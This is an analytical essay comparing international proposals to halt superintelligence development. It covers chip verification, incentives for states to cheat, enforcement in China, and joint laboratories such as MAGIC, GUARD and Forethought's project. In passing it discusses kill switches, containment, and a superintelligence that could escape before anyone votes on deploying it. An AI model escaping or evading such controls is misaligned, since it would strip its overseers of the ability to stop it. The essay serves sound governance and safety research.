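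Phase 1 would do well on some of these measures. It combines an independent Commission with mutual checking, and its checks could track a chip from sale to use. Miotti's description doesn't specify how much access inspectors would have or whether states could refuse inspections, and a suspicious government would fight over both terms. Inspectors need enough access to rule out a secret training run, but full access might show them how a rival's best models or military systems work.

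MIRI estimates that smugglers have brought 100,000 to 1 million H100s into China, which implies that many chips already aren't where official records put them. If inspectors found 99% of the smuggled chips, 1,000 to 10,000 would remain. Gathered in one place, 1,000 chips could reach 10^24 FLOP in about twelve days, and 10,000 could do it in little more than a day.

This evidence may not fully apply to a joint agreement, because the smugglers were evading American export controls that the Chinese government had no wish to enforce. Under an agreement, China would have promised to help find the chips. But the agreement would have to work even if China helped only half-heartedly, and nobody has yet shown that records can account for nearly every advanced chip.

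*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report, gives the most optimistic technical assessment. It makes deliberately pessimistic assumptions about the technology and the politics, and still finds that states could verify many possible agreements without speculative advances. Existing hardware would be enough for some of them, but checking how data centres develop and run AI would take a few years of serious effort. In one scheme, states would install specialised verification hardware in data centres and set up another data centre that both sides had verified, presumably so that neither would have to give its secrets directly to the other.

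The estimate of "a few years" is encouraging for a 20-year halt but less so for one that has to start at once, because it depends on large investments that governments would first have to make. Until then, an agreement would have to rely on chip counts, limits on data centre size and ordinary inspections.

### Checks built into chips

Miotti calls monitoring on the chip the gold standard. A chip could confirm that a training run is authorised, that the developer's licence is still valid and that the run hasn't exceeded its compute limit. Inspectors would then know far more about a data centre than nuclear inspectors know about a reactor. Miotti said in 2024 that people were already working on prototypes.

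A working laboratory prototype is still a long way from one that China and the United States would both trust. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, examined what would close that gap. Their design adds a second processor to an AI chip, inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. This processor lets outsiders verify claims about what the chip has done or will do.

Adapting the security modules already in commercial chips would be the fastest way to start, but Aarne and Petrie doubt that they would be secure enough. Manufacturers designed them to resist ordinary commercial threats, such as dishonest customers, who are much less capable than an intelligence service with years to work on the problem. Manufacturers also often rushed the designs to beat competitors, and most buyers can't judge how secure the modules are.

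States may also suspect that whoever designs the chip has left a backdoor in it. People have long speculated that America's National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards, and Chinese officials would remember this if an American company offered them a monitoring chip. Aarne and Petrie suggest that rival countries could design the mechanism together and make each other justify every choice. Alternatively, each bloc could build its own security processor, and every device would contain both and lock if their outputs disagreed. Each bloc would then need to trust only its own processor and the enclosure around the two, which could itself have several layers built by different blocs.

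The duplication might raise the cost of security from 5% to 10% of the chip's price, which governments could easily afford. The enclosure is a harder problem because engineers have good mathematical methods for checking software and a chip's logical design, but much weaker ones for showing that nobody can physically tamper with a device.

Aarne and Petrie think a basic version could spread fairly quickly and that very high assurance would take longer. Neither version helps with chips that companies have already bought. Scholefield and colleagues note that owners might have to modify or retire these chips, and that a registry would have to track every one until they did. Aarne and Petrie accept that small amounts of unregistered compute would probably remain, but argue that this wouldn't matter for the most powerful models. Their argument is reasonable only as long as dangerous AI needs large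 clusters.

### When cheating pays

Even perfect inspections only change what a government can expect if it cheats; they don't make it want to comply. A simple example shows how inspections change that expectation. The numbers are invented, and only their relative size matters.

Let S be what a member gets from the agreement, such as access to chips and a share of GUARD's results. Let G be the extra gain from cheating successfully. A cheat who is caught in time loses S and also suffers a penalty, P. If p is the probability of being caught in time, a member gains by cheating when:

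(1 − p) × G > p × (P + S)

The left side is the expected gain and the right side is the expected loss. They are equal when:

p = G ÷ (G + P + S)

If G is 100, P is 60 and S is 40, the agreement needs at least a 50% chance of catching a cheat. If the chance is only 30%, cheating has an expected gain of 70 and an expected loss of 30, so a government that cares only about these numbers will cheat. At 70%, the expected gain is 30 and the expected loss is 70.

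| Situation | G | P | S | Detection needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 100 | 60 | 40 | 50% |
| Penalty doubled | 100 | 120 | 40 | 38% |
| Shared benefits doubled | 100 | 60 | 80 | 42% |
| No shared benefits | 100 | 60 | 0 | 63% |
| Member can make its own chips | 100 | 20 | 10 | 77% |
| Member suspects a rival of cheating | 160 | 60 | 40 | 62% |
| Member sees a 10% risk of catastrophe | 40 | 60 | 40 | 29% |

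Penalties and shared benefits both reduce how much detection the agreement needs, but they depend on each other. Shared benefits deter cheating only if the other members would withdraw them. In the formula, detection counts only if it happens before a forbidden training run finishes, which is why Phase 0 is meant to lengthen breakout time.

A country that makes its own chips has less to fear from sanctions and less to gain from membership, so detection has to work much better to deter it from cheating. Detection also has to work better when a member suspects a rival of cheating. In that row, the member sees a 20% chance that a rival is cheating successfully and would lose 300 if the rival won. Successful cheating would protect the member from that expected loss of 60, which raises its gain from 100 to 160. Good inspections therefore make a government more likely to be caught if it cheats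 and give it less reason to think that it needs to cheat in self-defence.

The last row depends on how dangerous the government thinks superintelligence is. Here the government sees a 90% chance that cheating successfully will gain it 100 and a 10% chance that it will lose 500, so G falls to 40. If the loss were greater than 900, the government would have no reason to cheat even if nobody could catch it.

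The plans assume that nobody can control superintelligence. If every government believed that, the agreement would need little enforcement. The inspections are mainly for governments that doubt it, or that think their rivals do. Miotti would tell every country that it is at risk too, and this may do more for compliance than any penalty the Commission could impose. The War on the Rocks article argues that verification can't create a shared interest in restraint where there is none.

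The example leaves out a great deal, including that governments don't know these probabilities, that their leaders change, and that a ministry or an army may cheat without telling the leader. Using a more detailed model of the same kind, Aarne and Petrie find that an agreement could be stable with reasonable parameter values, but they list the model's all-or-nothing actions and outcomes as limitations.

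The shared benefits are the easiest part of the plan to improve. Giftson's red-teaming entry called for more incentives to draw states in, and according to Longterm Wiki, its reviewer saw the lack of incentives to join in Phase 0 as a real issue. Scholefield and colleagues cite research finding that treaties work better when they concern trade or finance and include enforcement. One proposal in their review would require members to restrict trade in AI products with countries that don't meet the common standards. A government that would ignore a warning from the Commission might take the loss of export markets more seriously.

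### How the agreement might fail inside China

The payoff example treats a country as one decision-maker. Another entry in the 2025 red-teaming exercise looked at who would have to carry out *A Narrow Path* in China, and found four doubtful assumptions.

The plan relies on regulators independent enough of politics to shut projects and dissolve companies. In China, central officials, local governments and favoured businesses can all put pressure on a regulator. The author cites the failed hopes for independent regulation of the electricity industry in the early 2000s and the political intervention around Ant Group's planned share sale in 2020. China's present AI regulators tend to enforce rules in bursts that follow the priorities of the state or the Communist Party. A regulator might start by overlooking a small reporting error and, after many concessions, end up protecting a forbidden project.

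Even a determined central government depends on local officials to enforce its rules, and those officials win promotion for growth and investment. During the national campaign against air pollution from 2013 to 2017, local governments in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitors to protect their industries. This changed only when Beijing sent its own inspection teams. A province that sees an AI company as important to its economy, as Anhui might see the speech-technology company iFlytek, would have similar reasons to limit what inspectors find.

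The companies may not comply either. For example, the retailer Pinduoduo's app exploited weaknesses in Android phones to collect users' data and interfere with rival apps, and the company's internal oversight was too weak to stop it. Rules that rely on AI developers to police themselves would probably work no better at a similar company, especially as developers learn to build stronger models with less compute.

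The last assumption is that the government's interests stay the same. China has more reason to comply while it needs foreign chips and markets, and less once it can make advanced chips in large numbers. The payoff table shows the same change, with the level of detection needed rising from 50% to 77%. An agreement that was stable when China signed it could become unstable ten years later even if neither side lied about its intentions.

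The author's main proposal for dealing with weak regulators draws on China's civil nuclear industry, where IAEA inspectors work alongside two Chinese agencies that are part of Party-led ministries. Neither agency is independent in the Western sense, but the author considers the system competent and open enough to be a success. The agreement could likewise call for competence and verifiable results from China instead of regulatory independence.

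This is a sensible change, but nuclear power is an easier case than AI. As a recognised nuclear-weapon state, China chooses which civil facilities to offer for IAEA inspection, and its weapons programme is exempt. An AI agreement that let China choose which data centres to open would be nearly worthless. The Chinese government also gains from safe reactors whatever other countries do, whereas it might gain from a secret AI project precisely because others had stopped.

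The author suggests giving local governments equipment, training and common standards, which would double as a polite form of monitoring. The author also suggests stronger control from Beijing, but is unsure about this because more central control makes regulation less independent. The pollution case suggests that central control works when Beijing wants the rules enforced, but the same control would make cheating easier to organise if Beijing itself decided to cheat.

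The plan would use better records of computation and security features in chips to check the companies, perhaps with help from the Party committees already inside many of them. To keep the government interested, the agreement would combine sanctions with access to chips, senior roles in GUARD and an early promise to share the profits from any safe AGI. The promise of profits is the most useful of these if a country can make its own chips, because that country might still want a share of what everyone else builds.

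Dodge and Hochberg (2026), writing for an American think tank, argue that Beijing favours AI arms control because it intends to cheat. They expect American courts to make American companies comply, while the Communist Party ensures that Chinese companies don't. This reading of Chinese intentions would be hard to prove or disprove before an agreement exists. But the two legal systems do differ, which is a good reason to base verification on chips and inspections and give little weight to either country's domestic law.

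The red-teaming author warned against assuming that China can't or won't comply, because Chinese officials could take that as bad faith and respond in kind. The author also thought the United States and its leading AI laboratories might currently be the larger obstacle. Several of the four problems also exist in the United States, where states compete for data centres, companies lobby their regulators, and a new president can abandon a predecessor's agreement, as Donald Trump did with the Iran nuclear deal in 2018. A Chinese official working through the payoff table would have to include the chance that the United States leaves after the next election.

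### Whether Phase 1 comes too late

The red-teaming author also objected that *A Narrow Path* addresses defection by states only in Phase 1, when the halt is already under way. Taken literally, the objection isn't quite right. Phase 0 consists of national laws, so states have no agreement to break yet. That phase already includes monitoring hardware, and its licences and chip records would also give the Commission much of what it needs later. The Commission could verify compliance much more easily in a country that had already spent two years counting its own chips.

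But the objection's substance is stronger than its wording. During Phase 0, a country that keeps developing AI breaks no promise, faces no agreed penalty and loses no shared benefits. In the payoff example, P and S are both zero, so even near-certain detection wouldn't deter it. Countries that had stopped would see a rival pull ahead and would face pressure to weaken their own laws long before the Commission opened. The gap would matter most if the United States were the first to stop.

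Moving all of Phase 1 to the front would solve this but delay the halt, as MIRI's stages do. No country has begun Phase 0 as of December 2026, so ControlAI could still move some of Phase 1 forward. Work on chip mechanisms, a registry of data centres and trial inspections doesn't require anyone to stop developing AI, so governments could start on all of it before Phase 0 or alongside it. They could also have the penalties and shared benefits in place from the day the first large country halts, so that its rivals would know what they stood to gain by following. The chip mechanisms are the most urgent part, because inspectors will later have to find and count by hand every advanced chip sold without them.

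## One permitted developer, from MAGIC to GUARD

In *A Narrow Path*, many of the shared benefits that would keep states inside the agreement come from GUARD, a laboratory that member states would run together and that could do research too risky for anyone else. GUARD is a later version of MAGIC, which Hausenloy and colleagues proposed in October 2023. Most of the reasons for such a laboratory, and most of its problems, are easier to see in the MAGIC proposal.

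People often call such a project a "CERN for AI", after the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. Brundage's *My recent lecture at Berkeley* describes it as a single civilian effort, possibly spread over several sites, that pools resources from many countries and companies. MAGIC also needs a ban on other developers, which CERN has never had. CERN has the world's largest particle collider because nobody else has paid for a bigger one, though any country may build one. MAGIC would also keep many of its results secret, while CERN publishes its own.

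### The four properties of MAGIC

Hausenloy and colleagues argue that auditors test a model only after its developer has built it, which may be too late if the model's abilities grow quickly during training. Governments don't wait for someone to engineer a biological weapon before they control it. To act earlier, someone must watch each training run continuously and be able to abort it, and they conclude that this requires a single central facility. That doesn't quite follow, because inspectors could also watch training runs at three or four companies. The better argument for a monopoly is that a laboratory without rivals can stop without falling behind.

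Member states would give MAGIC its monopoly by law. They would require cloud providers to block any training run above about 10^24 FLOP and would check each other's enforcement. According to the paper, this should need no new domestic monitoring, since cloud providers already track the size of their customers' runs. But a company that trains models in its own data centre has no provider to block it. In the longer term, members would also keep a directory of advanced chips and withhold chips, chip designs and manufacturing equipment from states that stayed out or broke the rules. Researchers outside MAGIC could keep working on basic safety problems, perhaps with remote access to its computing power.

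The laboratory would mainly look for safer ways to build AI. It would start with models about as capable as GPT-4, one of the strongest at the time, and redesign them until people could understand how they worked and predict their limits. It would build more capable models only after proving that one at the current level was safe. If it couldn't prove this, it would stop and wait for a breakthrough. One candidate design is "cognitive emulation", which tries to keep a system's abilities predictable by making it imitate human reasoning. Another separates the part of a system that models the world from the parts that plan and act.

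Hausenloy and colleagues admit there is little empirical evidence for these designs. They also expect them to lose in an open market, which is a large part of why they want the ban. Even successful safety research could be dangerous, because someone could take a method for getting the same ability from a much smaller model and use it to make the largest models far stronger. MAGIC would therefore vet its research before sharing it, even with scientists from member countries.

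Security would be as strict as at a nuclear weapons site. The computers would have no internet connection, and scientists would work in separate groups, undergo background checks and have their private lives monitored. Leaking information could lead to prison, and scientists who left couldn't work on similar projects. The paper proposes a neutral location for the site, such as Singapore, which has technical expertise and good relations with the United States and China.

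The paper cites the Manhattan Project as its evidence that this can work. The American military kept the project secret from 1942 to 1946, although about 130,000 people worked on it at its peak. But it kept the secret mainly from the public. Soviet spies, including the physicist Klaus Fuchs, passed the bomb's design to Moscow. MAGIC would have to keep its secrets from the same kind of adversary while employing that adversary's citizens, and a thief would only need to copy a file.

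The remaining property is collective support. The United States and China might lead an initial coalition, which would have to promise early on to let every other country join. A small country would gain some influence over a technology it would otherwise just receive from foreign companies. Hausenloy and colleagues would have as many states as possible join the ban but, for security, let only a few people into the most advanced research. MAGIC would choose its scientists for their expertise, check them for conflicts of interest and security risks, and represent different countries where possible.

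The paper has much less on how members would govern the laboratory. It gives no voting rule and doesn't specify who would appoint the director or decide whether a model was safe enough to continue. It also doesn't defend the ban that the whole design depends on: "We do not address the political feasibility of implementing a moratorium." That is a fair limit for a short proposal, but it means the paper doesn't show how anyone would get the monopoly it describes.

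### What stays legal and who benefits

Most AI development would continue outside MAGIC, where companies could still build narrow systems for tasks such as reading medical images or detecting fraud. Hausenloy and colleagues accept that people could misuse models below the threshold, but consider these models largely controllable because they act under human supervision. That was a reasonable description of most AI products in 2023, but it fits today's AI agents poorly, since many of them carry out long tasks without anyone checking each step. The paper's reasoning would now support a lower threshold or a separate rule on autonomy.

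Members would share the benefits in two stages. MAGIC would first build narrow systems for science, extending AlphaFold's work on proteins to other problems, perhaps including a cure for cancer. After checking a discovery for safety risks, MAGIC could give it to every member, since each extra copy would cost almost nothing. If its systems proved safe enough, MAGIC would then build general-purpose AI that could automate a large share of human work, and members would divide the profits fairly.

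Profits are harder to share than discoveries, which one country can use without leaving less for others, and the paper offers no formula for dividing them. A country might claim a share based on its population, its financial contribution or the number of jobs it had lost, and each formula favours different members. The early benefits may also be smaller than they sound. A private company built AlphaFold, and private companies could still build such systems under the ban if they used less than 10^24 FLOP. MAGIC would have an advantage only if a scientific problem needed more compute than that or if its researchers were better.

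### How MAGIC became GUARD

In their paper for the 2023 summit, Miotti and Wasil proposed that MAGIC would also set the compute cap and update it as algorithms improved. Below the cap, it would certify the national regulators that decided whether a company's safety evidence was good enough. It would also maintain a "kill switch" for halting a training run or withdrawing a model in an emergency, and governments would practise using it. In one drill, officials would contact OpenAI and have ChatGPT taken offline for a few minutes.

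This arrangement would make MAGIC both a developer and the regulator of every other developer. It could lower the cap to protect its own importance, and it would have an interest in finding its own models safe. Miotti and Wasil propose a partial check, in which both MAGIC's researchers and world leaders would need convincing evidence before the laboratory built more powerful systems. But those leaders would get most of their technical advice from the laboratory that wanted to proceed.

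*A Narrow Path* assigns research to GUARD, the Global Unit for AI Research and Development, and compliance monitoring to a separate commission. This separation is a clear improvement, because inspectors have less reason to excuse a laboratory's mistakes if they don't run it. The commission should be able to inspect GUARD as thoroughly as it inspects any member's data centres.

On the Future of Life Institute Podcast, Miotti described GUARD as an outlet for competition. A country that might otherwise build powerful AI alone, and develop superintelligence by accident or on purpose, could instead put its scientists and money into the joint project. GUARD's security would let it do more advanced work than private companies could, and member states would receive whatever it had proved safe.

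The new order of steps also keeps disputes over the laboratory from delaying the halt. In the MAGIC paper, a few countries might start with national bans, but the worldwide ban depends on states also joining the laboratory, so a quarrel over its site or profits could delay that ban. Under *A Narrow Path*, countries have already stopped development through their own laws when they negotiate over GUARD, so the halt can continue even if the talks take five years. GUARD would also open without competitors, which would let it work slowly and abandon a dangerous design.

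However, the delay makes the shared benefits a weaker incentive. A country would give up AI development at the start and might wait many years for GUARD's first important result. A government that faces an election in two years may not put much value on a promised share of the results. Members could partly fix this by giving GUARD some narrow scientific projects from its first day, as the MAGIC paper suggests.

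GUARD would also be in a difficult position if the halt collapsed. If a large member left and started a secret project, for example, GUARD could keep to its careful methods and fall behind, or its remaining members could order it to race. GUARD would have some of the best researchers and computers in the world, so it could become one of the strongest competitors in the race that governments built it to end.

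One reader of the plan's announcement suggested that GUARD sell shares and paid access to its models, as AI companies do. The reader thought this might win over the industry, make GUARD more productive and shorten the dangerous period of the arms race. Revenue would make GUARD less dependent on its members' budgets. But shareholders and customers would want new models quickly, creating the pressure Miotti wants to remove, and there should be no arms race to shorten if the halt is working.

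### Power, misuse and delay

A monopoly on the most advanced AI would give enormous power to whoever controlled it. The podcast's host, Gus Docker, raised the related objection that a global ban on superintelligence needs an unacceptable degree of authoritarian control. Miotti replied that nobody may build a nuclear bomb in their backyard either, and few people regard this as tyranny. This is a good defence of the ban, but it doesn't help much with GUARD, which gives one institution more of a dangerous ability instead of taking it away from everyone. Nuclear weapons offer no precedent for that, because the world has never set up a joint laboratory for them.

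*AGI governance through multi-sovereign deterrence* addresses this problem. It proposes an international organisation that would hold most of the computing power for frontier AI in a few secure facilities. The organisation could cut off anyone's access to that compute, but states would keep their own ways to stop the organisation, ranging from off-switches that several states operate together to intervention by a single state in extreme cases. These checks make it harder for the organisation's leaders to seize power. They also give a suspicious or hostile member a way to disrupt the project, and intervention by one state could start the kind of conflict that MIRI's provisions on force already risk.

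People could still misuse GUARD's products even if its leaders were honest and its systems stayed under control. Miotti expects those products to resemble a much stronger AlphaFold that covers most of chemistry and biology. Such a system would have no goals of its own, but the wrong people could use it to design a disease that killed millions. GUARD would therefore release only what it had proved safe, and might restrict riskier results, for example by sharing them only with member governments.

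Docker asked what this would mean for a country such as Nigeria, which might join for the benefits and then find that most were too dangerous to share. The restricted channel is only a partial answer. If 100 governments each received a system that could design new pathogens, thieves would have 100 places to steal it from. GUARD could avoid much of this risk by keeping the system and sharing what it produced. Nigeria would then receive a new malaria drug, for example, but not the model that designed it. It would also depend on GUARD to choose which diseases to work on, so Nigeria's vote would matter more.

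Multinational projects are also often slow. The MAGIC paper cites ITER, the experimental fusion reactor in France, as a precedent for putting a technology in one place. ITER's members signed their agreement in 2006 and expected the reactor to start about ten years later, but they now expect research to begin in the 2030s. Hausenloy and colleagues recognise that a single secretive laboratory could be inefficient and that varied research groups would probably make faster progress on safety. They suggest a network of fewer than ten laboratories, each with its own scientific direction, though more sites would be harder to secure.

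A ten-year delay would make the laboratory irrelevant if others were free to keep developing advanced AI, because they would overtake it. If the halt stopped everyone else, the same delay would only postpone the benefits and test members' patience.

### Whether the laboratory would build superintelligence

Miotti says the final phase aims for "transformative AI, not superintelligence". GUARD would need to know where one ends and the other begins, and Miotti acknowledges that nobody can yet say. Because GUARD would be allowed to build more capable AI than anyone else, it would also be the most likely place for someone to build superintelligence by mistake. Good security prevents theft and may help contain an AI system, but it doesn't show researchers beforehand that their next model will be too capable to contain.

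The MAGIC paper sets no upper limit on capability. Its laboratory may keep building more capable systems as long as it proves each one safe. The *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, a proposal for a broader AI treaty, does set a limit. It would allow very high-risk AI only inside an international joint laboratory, and it would bar everyone, including the laboratory, from developing AI that posed an extreme risk to humanity until sufficient safety measures existed.

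GUARD would benefit from a rule like this because the people who most want to continue would no longer decide alone whether they may. Someone would still have to assign each system to the right category before it was built. The commission could do this only if its scientists were as good as GUARD's, and the best scientists would probably prefer to work at GUARD.

### Two designs that start without a halt

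Two recent proposals would create a multinational laboratory while letting other developers continue their own work. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) is a research note that its author calls work in progress. It models the project on Intelsat, the satellite consortium that the United States and its partners founded in 1964. The nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea. The first five already share intelligence, and the other four are essential to the supply of advanced chips. Companies and any other country, including China, could buy shares.

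*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) leaves out both the United States and China. (Adrien Abecassis, of the Paris Peace Forum, is not the Abecassis who co-wrote MIRI's agreement.) The blueprint, hosted by Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, is for "bridge powers", countries with considerable AI talent and computing power that are too small to keep up with the leaders alone. Its main concern is dependence on American or Chinese models. Countries that rely on these models could lose access to them in a dispute, but avoiding them could leave countries behind economically and militarily.

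| | MAGIC | GUARD | Forethought's project | Bridge powers' partnership |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on other developers | About 10^24 FLOP | No superintelligence or routes to it | 10^27 FLOP without approval, for members and countries that want its benefits | None |
| Members | All willing states, perhaps led by the United States and China | States in the oversight system | Nine founders led by the United States; others can buy in | Mid-sized powers |
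| Who benefits | Member states | Member states | Investors, plus a share for countries that respect the limit | Members, perhaps in proportion to their contributions |
| Final aim | General-purpose AI, if proved safe | Transformative AI short of superintelligence | Superintelligence | Models at or near the frontier |

### Who would control Forethought's project

Forethought describes voting in far more detail than the MAGIC paper does. The United States would hold 52% of the shares and the other eight founders 15% between them. Countries that respected the training limit would receive 10%, and the remaining 23% would be for sale. A simple majority would settle ordinary questions, so the United States could decide those alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or release its weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of the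 nine).

If every share carried a vote, the United States couldn't reach two-thirds without help. All nine founders together would have 67%, barely enough. But companies could buy shares without getting votes, and this could change the result. If the project counted only the shares that vote, the American part of the total would grow as companies bought more:

| Who buys the 23% for sale | Shares that carry votes | American share of the votes |
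|---|---|---|
| Countries only | 100% | 52% |
| Half countries, half companies | 88.5% | 58.8% |
| Companies only | 77% | 67.5% |
| Companies only, and the reserved 10% doesn't vote | 67% | 77.6% |

In the last two cases the United States would have two-thirds of the votes by itself, and only the rule about six founders would restrain it. Forethought's summary of the proposal includes that rule, but the draft treaty in its appendix requires only two-thirds of the votes. A government that negotiated from the draft text could give up its main protection without noticing. The founders could easily prevent this by adding the rule to the treaty or by counting votes as a fraction of all shares.

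The list of major decisions also omits the start of a larger training run, though it includes the choice of the company that builds the AI, the limits on the AI's values, and the AI's deployment. The United States might be able to order such a run alone, within a safety policy that two-thirds of the votes had approved. Given ControlAI's view of the danger, starting the run is the most important decision, because a superintelligence could escape before anyone voted on deploying it.

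Forethought proposes physical and technical safeguards as well as votes. Half of the computing power would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches in the data centres. If the technology allowed it, the project would encrypt the model's weights and split them among the founders, and six of the nine would have to agree to unlock them. This would protect against both theft and an American takeover. It would work best for a model in storage, because a model in use needs usable weights, and soldiers or police from the country hosting the computers could reach them first.

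Forethought proposes an American majority because it doubts that the United States would join without one. In return for accepting some limits, the United States would share the costs and secure its supply of chips. The other founders could also threaten to withhold chipmaking machines or sell them to China. Forethought concedes that such threats look unlikely today but would become more plausible if governments believed that AGI was close.

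### What a monopoly depends on

MAGIC can proceed carefully because the law stops its rivals. Forethought's project would try to make similar caution possible by staying far ahead of its rivals. Members would agree not to train models above 10^27 FLOP outside the project without approval, and countries that ignored the limit would lose all trade in AI. But that limit is a thousand times higher than MAGIC's, and a country such as China could refuse to accept it. The project would therefore pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt. With a big enough lead, it could pause for a few months at the most dangerous moments.

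Forethought accepts that this would bring AGI sooner and considers the extra control worth it. That trade-off makes sense if the project's researchers can solve the remaining safety problems in a few months. If they need 20 years, as ControlAI fears, the larger training runs would only bring the danger sooner. The project would also struggle to measure its lead, since it wouldn't know exactly what its rivals had achieved in secret.

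The bridge powers' partnership wouldn't seek a monopoly. It would have a few core sites, share its costs and results, and give its managers enough independence to avoid the slow consensus-building that has hampered other multinational projects. Its members would value it even if it never took the lead, because they would have models that no foreign government could switch off. By MAGIC's reasoning, the partnership would be a step backwards because it adds another developer that could lose control of its AI. Someone more worried about American or Chinese domination would see a third centre of power as an advantage.

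The partnership would also have trouble keeping up. By the blueprint's estimates, the other G7 countries together had about 79,000 H100-equivalents in October 2025, against 1,079,000 in the United States. The cost of a leading training run would rise from about $0.5 billion in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028, and that of a leading computing cluster from $3 billion to $20.6 billion. Abecassis and colleagues hope to compensate with talent and better methods. They count 87 of the 100 most-cited machine learning researchers as coming from, or working in, countries other than the United States and China. That figure includes people who left for American companies long ago, so it only shows how many the partnership could try to recruit. The partnership would also need American chips, which would leave it exposed to the kind of pressure it wants to escape.

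A single country could create a monopoly within its own borders more easily. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) considers an AGI project under the direct control of the American government. The Defense Production Act lets the president control the distribution of essential materials and services and compel companies to accept defence contracts. The government might stop everyone else in the country from training frontier models by claiming the necessary computing power for its own project, without formally taking over any company. But the Act has no force in China, so the project would still have a foreign rival with a new reason to hurry.

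So no charter can give GUARD the exclusivity it needs. If GUARD opened before the halt covered every serious competitor, its members would face the choice Forethought describes between building faster and falling behind. They could still negotiate its voting rules, security and division of profits in advance. Forethought recommends preparing designs early, in case a sudden change in political opinion leaves governments little time to choose one. Governments may also find it easier to agree on a fair division now, while none of them knows what the laboratory will produce or who will need it most.

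## How the halt is meant to end

Phase 2 of *A Narrow Path* (Flourishing) starts once countries have stopped work on superintelligence and have institutions strong enough to keep it stopped. Developers, above all GUARD, would then build what Miotti calls transformative AI, which is powerful enough to automate most mental and physical work but short of superintelligence. This is the vaguest of the three phases, but the other two depend on it, because a government that agrees to stop for 20 years will want to know what conditions would let it start again.

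### A science of intelligence

Miotti said on the Future of Life Institute Podcast that the problem would be simple if scientists knew how much intelligence makes a system a superintelligence. Governments could set a limit below that level, with a safety margin like those engineers use for bridges, and let developers build anything under it. Nobody can set that limit yet because nobody can measure intelligence directly. Scaling laws are formulas that relate a model's compute to its overall performance, but they only summarise past training runs and don't predict particular abilities.

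Phase 2 therefore begins with measurement. Researchers would compare AI systems with people on the same real tasks, much as the remote-worker test does in Phase 0, and work towards a theory that predicts what a system can do before anyone builds it. The podcast's host, Gus Docker, doubted that progress happens in this order, since engineers built working steam engines before they had a grand theory. Miotti answered that engineers can learn from a factory explosion because the rest of the world survives it, whereas an accident with superintelligence might leave nobody to learn from it. The designers of the first atomic bomb could at least calculate whether it would ignite the atmosphere, because they had a theory of nuclear physics.

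Miotti conceded that some later test explosions were still much larger than their designers expected. That is a problem for Phase 2, because a safety margin works only if it is larger than the theory's errors, and nobody would know how large those errors were in a new science.

Developers would also have to specify what a system must and mustn't do, precisely enough for someone to prove that it complies. Engineers already do this for some helicopter and nuclear software. Such proofs take a lot of work, so Miotti would begin with a system's core components, or with proofs that hold only under certain assumptions, such as a fixed amount of compute and no internet access. Narrow AI systems that prove theorems could help. AI has become far better at writing proofs since 2024, but general-purpose models do it best, and Phase 0 would restrict them.

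A proof also only shows that a system meets its specification. Engineers can specify what a helicopter's control software must do, but nobody has precisely defined harm for a system that can discuss anything.

So the best evidence of success would be a series of correct predictions. A developer would state in advance what a new system could and couldn't do, build it, and let outsiders check. On the podcast, Miotti didn't say how many correct predictions would be enough or who would judge them. The international commission from Phase 1 is the obvious candidate to judge them, because it would have inspectors and wouldn't build AI itself. Miotti thinks governments could lay the scientific foundations in less than 20 years if they hurried, but he expects most of their work to take longer than planned.

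The ban on superintelligence would remain even if the plan fully succeeded, because Phase 2 ends with transformative AI. Miotti doubts that an obedient superintelligence would do everything its enthusiasts hope for. Only one person can be the best at something, and some people want others to suffer, so no technology can satisfy everyone. People would still have to settle such conflicts by compromise and decide which jobs, such as political leadership, to keep for themselves.

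Miotti expects AI to automate most labour even during the 20-year halt, if progress continues at its current rate. That is hard to reconcile with Phase 0, which treats a system that outperforms remote workers as having crossed a compute threshold. Either regulators would license many such systems, making Phase 0 much looser than its rules appear, or the halt would delay most of the automation Miotti predicts.

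### What MIRI and Aguirre would require

MIRI's agreement has no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest that leaders might lift the restrictions once alignment researchers had solved problems for years and experts agreed that their methods would work on superintelligence. Leaders might also require strong controls on misuse, a cautious project under global monitoring, and progress on mass unemployment and the concentration of power. But the agreement's articles on duration and revision contain none of these conditions, so a future council could ignore them.

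The requirement for a track record is sensible, but a track record is weaker evidence than it sounds. If a safety method works on 20 new models in a row, it could still fail on up to 14% of similar models, at the usual 95% confidence level. Researchers would need about 300 successes in a row to get that figure below 1%. The result would still apply only to models like the ones tested, and a superintelligence would differ from them in the most important respect, its capability. Experts would therefore also need a good explanation of why the method should keep working.

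Scher and colleagues would prepare for a long halt, because nobody knows how hard alignment is, and shorten it if alignment work went well. They don't insist on decades, and they accept that five years might reduce the risk substantially. The technical body would keep testing the models that members trained within the limits. All members would meet every three years to review the agreement, though only the Executive Council could amend it.

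Aguirre would let powerful AI return case by case. Governments could adjust the compute caps, and a developer could avoid the strictest liability with a convincing safety case. For the most capable systems, regulators would require numerical guarantees of safety and control before anyone built them. This is a more practical way to end a halt than MIRI's because a regulator can approve one system without reopening the agreement. But a long series of individually reasonable approvals could bring the world close to AGI without anyone deciding that it should.

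Aguirre writes that people might later choose to build a controllable AGI, if that proves possible, or even to let machines run the world, if they could convince themselves that machines would do it better and treat people well. Either choice should follow deep scientific understanding and a global discussion, but Aguirre doesn't explain how that discussion would reach a decision. Aguirre also expects cheaper hardware to make the caps harder to maintain over the next decade, so governments might have to choose before that scientific understanding exists.

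### A permanent halt or a sudden end

Some people who favour slower, controlled development object that MIRI's agreement has no real exit plan. They worry that it might never end, or might end suddenly before the safety problems are solved.

The voting rules give some support to both worries. The United States and China each have a veto, so either could block a relaxation indefinitely, even if most scientists thought it was safe. A government might do this just because it expected its rival to benefit more. But either country could withdraw with twelve months' notice if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests. The departing country would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and its chipmaking equipment. A small country might comply, but the United States or China probably wouldn't, and could then start a large training run within hours of leaving.

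Scher and colleagues list stronger protections that they left out of the draft. The two countries could install switches that let each permanently shut off the other's clusters, or make chips that stop working unless several governments keep renewing their licences. These measures would make a sudden exit harder, but they would also let a hostile government damage its rival's economy during an unrelated dispute.

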